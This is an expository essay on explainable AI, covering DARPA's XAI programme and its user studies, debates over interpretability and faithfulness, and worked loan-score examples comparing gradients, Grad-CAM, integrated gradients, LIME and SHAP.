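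Charles River Analytics applied one method to both kinds of model, using a pedestrian detector and an agent that played the Atari game Amidar. The team searched a trained model for concepts that users cared about, systematically included or removed them, and built a causal model from the effects. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agents gave the team more trouble than it had expected, because many that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain.

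A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), reviewed research on explanation in psychology and the philosophy of science, developed a model of how people come to understand a system, and advised the other teams on how to test their work. It did not build an explainable system itself. Clancey had joined this part of the programme four decades after he began work on MYCIN.

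### How the programme tested explanations

DARPA considered measuring whether an explanation works to be a research problem in its own right. Its call proposes three levels of increasing difficulty. A basic system would explain individual decisions, a better one would convey the strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole, and the best would let the user find and correct the model's mistakes. DARPA thought that correction was probably out of reach for most machine learning methods of the time.

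The Naval Research Laboratory served as independent evaluator and prepared a framework with help from the IHMC team. Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions, in each of which users perform a task with an AI system:

1. The explainable system gives no explanations.
2. It explains every recommendation, decision and action.
3. It gives only partial explanations, so that researchers can assess particular features of them.
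4. Users work with a state-of-the-art system that offers no explanations.

The first and second conditions can be compared directly because they use the same underlying system and differ only in the explanations. Comparing the second condition only with the fourth would not have shown whether users did better because of the explanations or because one system was more accurate. Comparing the first with the fourth shows whether the explainable design reduced performance.

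For each system, the researchers would measure how accurate the model was and how effective its explanations were. They could check the explanations against criteria for a good explanation and ask users how satisfied they were. They could also test whether users could predict what the system would do in new situations, did their task better, and knew when to trust it.

None of these categories directly measures whether an explanation matches what the model computed. The prediction test comes closest, since a user with a false picture of the system should often predict its behaviour wrongly. DARPA had told applicants that an explanation need not persuade the user that it was correct, only give an understandable rationale for the decision, so an explanation could meet this standard by being easy to follow, even if it was wrong.

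During the first 18 months, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own evaluation, and the first formal round took place in autumn 2018. For the remaining 30 months, the call had specified tests on common problems set by the government's evaluator. By 2019, Gunning and Aha described these problems as chosen jointly by the developers and the evaluator. A method for explaining drones and one for explaining image searches are harder to compare if they are never tested on the same task.

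### Nearly 12,700 participants

In his July 2021 slides, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, Matt Turek of DARPA reported that 12,700 people took part in the user studies. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked through an experiment on their own, for instance on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. DARPA had intended to test its systems on people with average expertise in the task. Anonymous online workers can meet that standard for questions about everyday photographs, but probably not for intelligence analysis.

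Turek lists six takeaways:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- An explanation improves performance only if the task is hard enough for the explanation to help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and they are especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make users perform worse.
- Measurements can change over time.
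- Systems that also accept advice from the user gain significantly more trust than systems that only explain.

The slides give no effect sizes for these findings and do not separate participants who used classifiers from those who used agents. Still, the list is fairly sober for a programme presenting its own results, since it distinguishes what users like from what helps them and includes the finding that an explanation can do harm. The finding about wrong answers is encouraging if it holds up, because users gain little from an explanation of a correct answer they would have accepted anyway.

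Turek also presents four results from individual projects. Berkeley researchers used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier relied on the same sort of evidence as in training, and to correct some of its mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, and by about 1.4 percentage points each on dogs and aircraft. In a Rutgers project with GE Healthcare, radiologists saw examples that explained how a program diagnosed collapsed lungs in medical images. They could then predict the program's answer better than the condition itself.

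Carnegie Mellon researchers built a tool for finding hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a classifier. Another Berkeley project let users give written advice to a self-driving car. Three of the four results concern image classifiers, and one of those three came from a university whose team had joined the programme to work on reinforcement learning. DARPA chose to display these four results near the end of the programme, but they are too few to show how the programme divided its effort.

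### Two later accounts of the programme

The original documents contradict a common account that DARPA's programme began with a narrower focus on supervised learning and later expanded to broader tasks, including RL. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) give this account in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same title as Saulières's survey, and trace the recent interest in explaining RL agents to the programme.

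DARPA's plan did not change in the way Milani and colleagues describe. The agency named reinforcement learning (RL) as one half of the problem in August 2016, before it had chosen any teams. Gunning's report of November 2017 divides the 11 teams between the two areas in the same way as the 2019 article. It also lists Manuela Veloso, who co-wrote the survey with Milani, as a member of the Carnegie Mellon team, so RL researchers were present from the first year. Milani and colleagues may have been thinking of the published work, which could have taken longer to appear for agents than for classifiers.

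DARPA, the field's best-known funder, paid six teams to work on autonomous agents from 2017, but the separate literature on explaining reinforcement learning agents was still small in 2020. Neglect by DARPA was therefore probably not the main reason the field concentrated on supervised models.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the programme funded post hoc techniques, which explain a model after training, "like LIME and Grad-CAM". The programme cannot have paid for the creation of LIME, because its call for proposals already cites the LIME paper as an example of promising work. The claim about Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps for image networks, is better supported, since Gunning and Aha list it among the Raytheon BBN team's techniques.

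Afroogh and colleagues also argue that the programme brought post hoc methods into the mainstream and left models that are interpretable by design as something of an afterthought. But such models were one of the three strategies in DARPA's own plans, and the Dallas team built its whole project on them. The programme did attract wide attention. Gunning's 2017 report reproduces 14 press headlines about explaining AI from April to November of that year, five of which name DARPA. Researchers who took up the subject after reading about the programme did not have to follow DARPA's plan, and they could already use LIME, which worked on any classifier.

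## The field's main concepts and the disputes over them

An invented example can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. Suppose the bank that refused the loan has two programs for judging applications, both trained on the same repayment records. One is a points table that adds 1 point for every £5,000 of income, then subtracts 1 point for every £2,000 of debt and 2 points for every late payment in the past two years. The bank lends to anyone with at least 5 points. The other is a neural network with two million weights. An applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £4,000 and one late payment scores 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 on the table, and both programs reject her.

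### Kinds of explanation

The points table is an inherently interpretable model, meaning one simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly. The loan officer can show the applicant the sum that produced the refusal. The network's calculation is far too long for that, so the bank needs a post hoc explanation. Weld and Bansal (2018) describe the tradeoff in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*. Users can see exactly what an interpretable model does, but it may perform worse. A post hoc explanation can accompany whichever model performs best, but it differs from how that model works.

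A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need local explanations to justify a particular decision, such as a rejected loan, and global ones to look for bias or learn about the world. A local explanation might show the applicant that her income was too low, but not that the network rejects almost everyone from one part of town. The full points table is a global explanation, and her own sum is a local one. For the network, the bank might use a decision tree like TREPAN's as a global explanation and LIME for a local one.

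A method is model-agnostic if it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, and model-specific if it depends on a certain kind of internal structure. An outside auditor who can't see the weights of a bank's scoring network can still test it by altering applications and comparing the scores. The bank's engineers can use the weights to calculate directly how a small change in income would move the score. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, note that the direct calculation is more efficient than repeated testing but can miss important parts of how information flows through a network.

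### Faithful or merely convincing

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Suppose a model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation cites her late payment. This explanation is unfaithful but plausible, since lenders do worry about late payments and the loan officer would probably accept it. An explanation that cited the postcode would be faithful, even if it sounded odd to the officer.

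Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often don't say whether they are measuring faithfulness or plausibility. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also think that users performing better with explanations is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because the explanations look more sensible when the answer is correct, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

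### Two words with several meanings

Researchers disagree about whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean different things. Jacovi and Goldberg use the terms interchangeably, as does Miller (2017) in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Gilpin and colleagues call a system interpretable if it gives descriptions that a person can understand. To be explainable, it must also be able to defend its actions, answer relevant questions and withstand an audit. Under their definitions, every explainable model is interpretable, but the reverse is not always true.

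Others arrange the terms the opposite way. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* treats interpretability as the broader goal and explanations as tools for reaching it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reserves "interpretable" for models like the points table and calls a black box "explainable" when a second model is attached to explain it. But *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reports a definition in which explainability concerns a model's internal logic and mechanics, which Rudin thinks explained black boxes fail to reveal.

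If a software company tells a bank that its credit model is "explainable", the bank can't tell whether it can inspect the model's workings or will only receive a separate program that describes them.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that machine learning papers used "interpretability" to mean several different things. He separated post hoc explanation from transparency, which concerns how the model itself works, and divided transparency into three kinds.

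Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person could easily do this with the points table, but not with a table of 4,000 lines. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. However, a tree that is hard to take in as a whole can still be easy to follow for a single decision. With a balanced tree of 1,024 endings, the bank would need to ask only ten yes-or-no questions to reach a decision on one applicant.

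Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The points table has this property because anyone knows what £5,000 of income is. It would lose it if the bank replaced income with a "composite index 7" built from thirty other figures. Even familiar inputs can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

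The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on new data. Deep learning offered no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. The guarantee matters to the bank if it retrains its model every month without close supervision, but it doesn't help the applicant.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later presented these properties as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't seem right under Lipton's definitions. A three-line table whose inputs are composite indices 7, 8 and 9 would be simulatable, because it is easy to calculate by hand, but it would not be decomposable if nobody could say what the indices mean.

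The distinction also weakens the common view that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. According to Lipton, linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep ones, and these inputs make the models less decomposable. He focused mainly on supervised learning because his interest began with this comparison, and he left reinforcement learning for later work.

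### Why a good score may not be enough

Some systems don't need to provide explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite sorting mail by postal code, where mistakes have no serious consequences, and avoiding collisions between aircraft, where engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly that people trust the system without an explanation. They argue that the need for explanation comes from designers stating the problem incompletely.

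The bank's training objective might leave out fairness. Even if the bank adds protection for some groups, there may be biases nobody has thought of. An explanation can reveal such a gap, for example by showing how much the network relies on postcodes. People must then decide whether that reliance is acceptable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. If a bank's neural network gives a loan applicant a 30% chance of defaulting, the bank is uncertain whether she will repay, but it can use that number to set an interest rate. A bias in the network that the bank doesn't know about is an example of incompleteness, because the bank can't account for it in its calculations. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe similar gaps in science, where nobody can fully define "knowledge" as a target for training, and in safety, where engineers can't list every situation in which a complex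 system might fail.

Lipton had made a similar diagnosis a year earlier and added a problem specific to lending. Borrowers can improve their ratio of debt to available credit by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. A model that was accurate on past customers can become less accurate once applicants learn how it works. In Lipton's view, reinforcement learning wouldn't remove the underlying difficulty, because it also needs a well-defined number to maximise.

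### What people want from an explanation

Miller reviewed more than 250 publications and drew four conclusions for AI. The first is that, as Hilton held, why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one event happened rather than another. Miller calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". The foil often goes unstated, but the right answer depends on it.

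If the applicant means "why was I refused instead of accepted?", the bank can answer that an income of £45,000 would have given her 9 − 2 − 2 = 5 points. She may instead be comparing herself with a neighbour who got a loan. The neighbour also earns £30,000 but has no debts or late payments, and so scores 6. Since their incomes are the same, the bank should mention her debts and the late payment. If she is asking why the bank refused her this year but accepted her last year, when she earned £45,000 and everything else was the same, the answer is that her income has fallen. A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a general one, because the bank only has to find what differs between the two cases.

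Secondly, people rarely expect to hear every cause of an event. They select one or two, in ways that reflect their own biases. Thirdly, causes usually satisfy people more than probabilities do. Telling the applicant that 30% of similar borrowers default would not help much unless the bank also said why. Fourthly, explanation is social. It is part of a conversation, and the person explaining adapts it to what the listener seems to know. Miller argues that merely displaying a chain of causes is not the same as giving an explanation.

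These findings can conflict with faithfulness. An explanation that mentions two causes out of fifty omits most of the calculation, and the two that satisfy the listener may not be the ones that mattered most. Miller accepts that persuasion could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause, for instance when the aim is to get people to act in a beneficial way. Gilpin and colleagues consider it fundamentally unethical to simplify a description to increase trust when users can't understand its limitations. They recommend also offering more detailed versions, so that people can choose how much simplicity to give up for accuracy. The bank, for example, could give the applicant two reasons and provide the rest if she asks.

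### Does the bank have to choose between accuracy and clarity?

Rudin disputes the DARPA programme's assumption that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which she calls a myth. She objects that the agency's "notional" chart of the trade-off has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubts that a fair comparison could have produced the chart, since it would make little sense to test a 1984 decision-tree method against a 2018 deep network.

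Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or income. She writes that complex classifiers and much simpler ones often perform about equally well on such data when it is well prepared. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains for images, but argues that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

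Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a program called CORELS produced a short rule list that performs about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

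CORELS learned these rules from data by balancing errors against length:

$$\min_{f \in F} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i] \;+\; \lambda \times \text{size}(f) \right)$$

The first part is the share of training examples that the list gets wrong, and the second is a penalty for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. If the bank could choose between three rules with a 20% error and six rules with an 18% error, the totals would be 0.23 and 0.24, so it would get the shorter list. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

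A short list also reduces the chance of a clerical mistake. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it first appears. Rudin says that COMPAS is a black box because the company keeps it secret, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that a free rule list can do as well as a secret questionnaire, which matters for the courts, but it doesn't show whether simple models can match the best complex ones. Rudin's evidence that they can comes from other studies, in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted repeat arrests about equally well.

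The evidence in Weld and Bansal is mixed. They report that linear models are often inaccurate, but that a more flexible kind of interpretable model can compete with neural networks if the data have a moderate number of meaningful features. It has the form

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where each feature $x_j$ has its own curve $f_j$, and some pairs of features have a joint term. In a loan model, the curve for income could rise steeply up to £40,000 and then level off, and the bank could plot it and look.

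Rich Caruana and colleagues trained such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia and found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk, probably because these patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model was accurate on its test data but would have badly underestimated the risk for an asthmatic who had not been treated. Doctors who can see the asthma term can set it to zero.

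### Must explanations of black boxes be wrong?

Rudin's other main argument is about faithfulness. She defines an explanation, in the usual sense, as a second model that imitates most of a black box's behaviour. If it imitated the black box perfectly, people could use it instead, so she reasons that it must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for a tenth of a bank's applicants, the bank can't trust it for any particular one.

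As with TREPAN's trees, a simple model could match all of the original model's answers without being faithful to how it reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them. Rudin thinks it was wrong to conclude that COMPAS itself depended on race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, and these could account for the pattern. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

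The argument works best against explanations that use a second model to imitate the network. The statement "with an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" doesn't imitate the network, and the bank can check whether it is true by running the network again with that income. Rudin objects to counterfactual explanations like this one for a different reason. The smallest change that would reverse the decision may differ from person to person, and the explanations don't help anyone combine the model's answer with facts it never received. This is a reasonable objection to their usefulness, but it doesn't show that they are false.

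Replying to her, Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an explanation which approximates a model will fail somewhere, but think researchers should measure how faithful it is, and for which models and inputs, instead of demanding perfection. An explanation of the bank's network might be reliable for salaried applicants and poor for the self-employed. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Some researchers had described attention mechanisms, which weight different parts of a network's input, as inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the network's reasoning.

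A more basic objection is that people may not need to understand a model that works. *"Just" accuracy?* summarises the philosopher Alex London's view that accuracy should come first in medicine, where doctors often can't explain how a treatment works and patients are no worse off. This argument is persuasive when somebody can check the accuracy, as in a drug trial, but less so in the pneumonia case, where the test data contained the same misleading pattern as the training data.

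Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies find it hard to profit from a rule list anyone can copy.

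For lending, Rudin seems to me to have the better case, or at least a strong reason to make the bank test a simple model first. Simple models do well on the kind of features found in loan files, and Lipton reports that the US credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and gave interpretability as a reason. Her case is weaker for images and text. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, lists interpretable reinforcement learning as the last of ten unsolved technical challenges.

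### Whether "interpretability" names anything

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so no one can say whether a technical property, such as having few rules, amounts to it. She adds that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as preventing discrimination, and can often pursue that purpose without it. For example, a bank could check for discrimination by comparing how often its network rejects loan applications from men and women with similar repayment records, without examining how the network works.

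That comparison works only for groups the bank has thought to compare. Doshi-Velez and Kim worry most about biases nobody anticipated, and an explanation may be the only warning of those. Krishnan's advice to name the goal is still useful, and Grote does something similar for medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He names two goals, making sure that a model works in new settings and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together, and considers opacity a problem in so far as it could undermine them.

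Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, also blame confused terms for much of the trouble, but they are more optimistic. They hold that neural networks are explainable because four familiar philosophical accounts of explanation apply to networks just as they do to any other scientific phenomenon.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and relies on Lipton's three kinds of transparency to classify its models. Afroogh and colleagues complain that researchers pursue incompatible goals under one name, and that loose definitions help the field's defenders evade criticism. In their own glossary, a model can be opaque to one group and clear to another. For example, a bank's engineers might understand a model that its loan officers do not.

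The glossary defines explainable AI as the use of a second, approximate model or a measure of each variable's importance. Afroogh and colleagues say that if the second model were completely faithful, the first would no longer count as a black box. If so, nobody could show that an explanation of a black box was completely faithful, whatever the experiments found.

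## How the standard methods explain a single prediction

The usual methods for explaining a single prediction are gradient saliency, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers on explaining AI and counted their citations. The papers on these five methods were the computer science papers that the field's computer scientists cited most. All five are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output. They can give different scores for the same prediction, and a model with two inputs is enough to show why.

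Suppose a bank gives an applicant 10 points for a steady job, 20 points for a clean repayment record and a further 30 points if she has both. Write $a=1$ if she has the job and $a=0$ if she doesn't, and use $b$ in the same way for the record:

$$f(a,b) = 10a + 20b + 30ab$$

An applicant who has both the job and the record scores 60, and one who has neither scores 0. The second applicant's file is the baseline, the input that a method compares with the one it explains. Of the 60 points, 10 clearly belong to the job and 20 to the record. The methods differ in how they assign the 30 points for having both.

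### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. Training a neural network involves a backward pass through the layers to find the gradient for each weight. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the same kind of pass to find the gradient for each pixel.

Let $S_c(I)$ be the network's score for category $c$ on image $I$. The score is a complicated function of the pixels, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

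$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $b$ is a constant. The saliency map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel. A colour image has three values of $w$ per pixel, and the map uses the largest absolute value. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected these to lie on the object. They used the maps to enter a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on category labels, not on the objects' positions.

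Applying this to the loan score means treating $a$ and $b$ as if they could take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient for the job is $10 + 30b$, which is 40 for an applicant with a clean record. The gradient for the record is $20 + 30a$, which is 50 for an applicant with a job. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the value of its input. Both inputs are 1 here, so the results are still 40 and 50.

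These add up to 90, although the score is only 60, because each feature gets the full 30 points for the combination. The numbers therefore don't divide up the score, but they do correctly measure how much the applicant would lose if only one feature changed. Her score would fall by 40 points, from 60 to 20, if she lost only her job, and by 50 if she lost only her clean record.

Gradients can also miss a feature entirely. Suppose a score rises with income up to £40,000 and then stays level. For someone who earns £80,000, a small change in income doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though her income gave her the maximum number of points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a function of this shape in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue that plain gradients are inadequate for attribution.

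### Grad-CAM

If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, some pixel-level methods produce almost the same image to explain "cat" as to explain "dog". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) separates the two more clearly by using a deeper layer of the network.

Their method is for convolutional networks, the usual type for images when they wrote. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of grids called feature maps, and each map records where in the image some pattern occurs. The last of these layers detects fairly complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still keeps track of their rough positions. Grad-CAM takes a photograph and a category $c$ and proceeds as follows:

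1. It runs the photograph through the network and keeps the feature maps $A^k$ from the last convolutional layer.
2. It computes the gradient of the category's score $y^c$ for every cell of every map.
3. It averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives the map one weight for the category.
4. It adds up the maps using these weights and replaces negative totals with zero.

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\!\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

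For instance, suppose one map detects pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", while another detects floppy ears and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with activity 4 in the first map and 1 in the second gets (0.5 × 4) − (0.2 × 1) = 1.8. A cell with activity 0 in the first and 3 in the second gets −0.6, which becomes zero. Selvaraju and colleagues zero out the negative cells because those cells probably belong to other categories.

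The result is a coarse heat map, only 14 by 14 cells for AlexNet, stretched to cover the photograph. It can show that the network's score for "tiger cat" depends on the area where the cat is, but not whether the stripes or the ears mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the heat map by a fine-grained pixel map to recover such detail. The loan model has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM can't explain its score.

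### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve the problem of the level score by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. They draw a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, average each feature's gradient along the line, and multiply the average by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

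In the loan example, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for the job rises steadily from 10 to 40, averaging 25. The gradient for the record rises from 20 to 50, averaging 35. The attributions are therefore 25 and 35, which add up to 60. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The high earner also gets credit for her income, because the line from £0 to £80,000 crosses the range where the score is still rising.

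A computer approximates the average by taking gradients at a limited number of points. With 20 equal steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, the loan example gives 25.75 and 35.75, which sum to 61.5. With 300 steps, the sum is 60.1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. They advise users to check the sum and add more steps if it is too far off.

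The user also has to choose the baseline. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, which contains no objects and gets a score near zero. A low score alone isn't enough, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that it scored zero for "elephant", and the attributions might then reflect the alteration. But with a black baseline, black pixels in the photograph get no credit, even if they are part of a black cat, because $x_i - x_i' = 0$.

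The method has helped people find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The network sensibly treated "how many" as a sign that the answer is a number, but it also treated the name "charles" as a sign that the answer is yes or no. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

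They defend integrated gradients with axioms, which are properties they think every attribution method should have. One is that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. They also argue that among methods that follow a path from the baseline to the input, only the straight line always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. The paper gives four new sets of axioms, and for each set, integrated gradients is the only method within a certain class that satisfies it.

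### LIME

LIME doesn't need gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the simple surrogate model $g$ that best imitates the black box $f$ near the input $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to inputs near $x$. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by limiting a linear model to ten features.

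LIME first translates the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text, these are words, each present or absent, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, each visible or greyed out. LIME then removes parts at random, perhaps thousands of times, runs the classifier on each altered version, and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. It presents the slopes of this linear model as the explanation.

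The loan example has only four possible files, so random sampling is unnecessary. Let each file's weight halve for every feature that differs from the applicant's:

| Job ($a$) | Record ($b$) | Actual score | Weight | Score from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 56.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | ½ | 16.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | ½ | 26.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | −13.3 |

The best linear fit is $g = -13.3 + 30a + 40b$, so LIME would report 30 for the job and 40 for the record. A linear formula can't reproduce a bonus for a combination, so the fitted model is wrong about every file, though it comes closest on the applicant's own.

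The slopes also depend on settings unrelated to the bank. If all four files have equal weight, the slopes are 25 and 35. As the weights of the other files shrink towards zero, the slopes approach the gradients, 40 and 50. Ribeiro and colleagues write their linear model without a constant term, and leaving out the constant here changes the slopes from 30 and 40 to 22 and 32. They chose the weighting by judgement, so nothing in the method makes any one of these pairs correct.

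LIME can still expose gross errors. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of new examples. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category, so the classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection that would not help it classify messages from elsewhere.

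Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their brownish tint, greying out patches won't reveal this, because the tint is everywhere. A linear model may also fit poorly if the classifier behaves very irregularly even close to the input, though users can at least measure how well the linear model matches the classifier on the altered samples. Wachter and colleagues also object that a loan applicant cannot easily tell how far from her own case such a local model remains valid.

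### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount that member adds to the winnings on joining, across every possible joining order. To explain a prediction, the method treats the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

The loan example has two orders. If the job comes first, it adds 10 points, and the record then adds 50. If the record comes first, it adds 20 and the job then adds 40. The job's average is (10 + 40) / 2 = 25, and the record's is (50 + 20) / 2 = 35. For a set $F$ of features, the general formula is

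$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what "missing" means. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define it as not knowing the feature's value. In their method, SHAP, $f(S)$ is the model's average output over all cases that share the known values. The explanation therefore starts from the average score over all cases rather than the score for a blank input.

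Suppose half of the bank's applicants have a steady job, half have a clean record, and the two are unrelated. The average score is 22.5. Learning only that this applicant has a steady job raises her expected score to 35, and learning only that she has a clean record raises it to 40. SHAP averages each fact's contribution over the two orders in which the facts can be learned, which gives 16.25 for the job and 21.25 for the record. Together these account for the difference between the average of 22.5 and her score of 60.

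Now suppose that the applicants with steady jobs are the same ones who have clean records. The average score is 30, and learning either fact reveals the other, so whichever comes first adds 30 points and the second adds nothing. Each gets 15. These values differ from the earlier ones because the population of applicants changed, even though the bank's formula stayed the same. In practice, Lundberg and Lee often simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which would again give 16.25 and 21.25.

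They prove that only Shapley values have three properties at once, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature:

- Local accuracy: the numbers, together with the starting value, add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before whatever the other features are, its number doesn't go down.

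The proof assumes a definition of "missing", so it can't determine whether the applicant should get 25 and 35 or 16.25 and 21.25.

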